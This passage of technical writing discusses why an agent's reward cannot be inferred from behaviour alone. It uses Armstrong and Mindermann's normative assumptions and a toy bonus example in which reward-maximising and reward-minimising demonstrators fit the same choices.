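Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough. They cite an early attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. Skalse and Abate's robustness results are consistent with that hope,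 since they rest on one such assumption, that the best actions are the most frequent.

The bonus test relies on an assumption about how the demonstrator's choices relate to its reward. Suppose the demonstrator switches to "go" when the bonus appears. This fits an agent that maximises its reward and values the bonus at 0.1, but also one that minimises its reward, with the sign of every reward reversed and the bonus worth −0.1. If the observer knows from elsewhere that the bonus is good for the demonstrator, this rules out the minimising agent, which would have avoided going. An agent that seeks bonuses but minimises everything else would still fit. To exclude it, the observer has to assume that the demonstrator pursues the bonus in the same way as the rest of its reward.

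Asking the demonstrator directly is often sensible, but the answer is also behaviour, so using it requires an assumption about how answers relate to preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.
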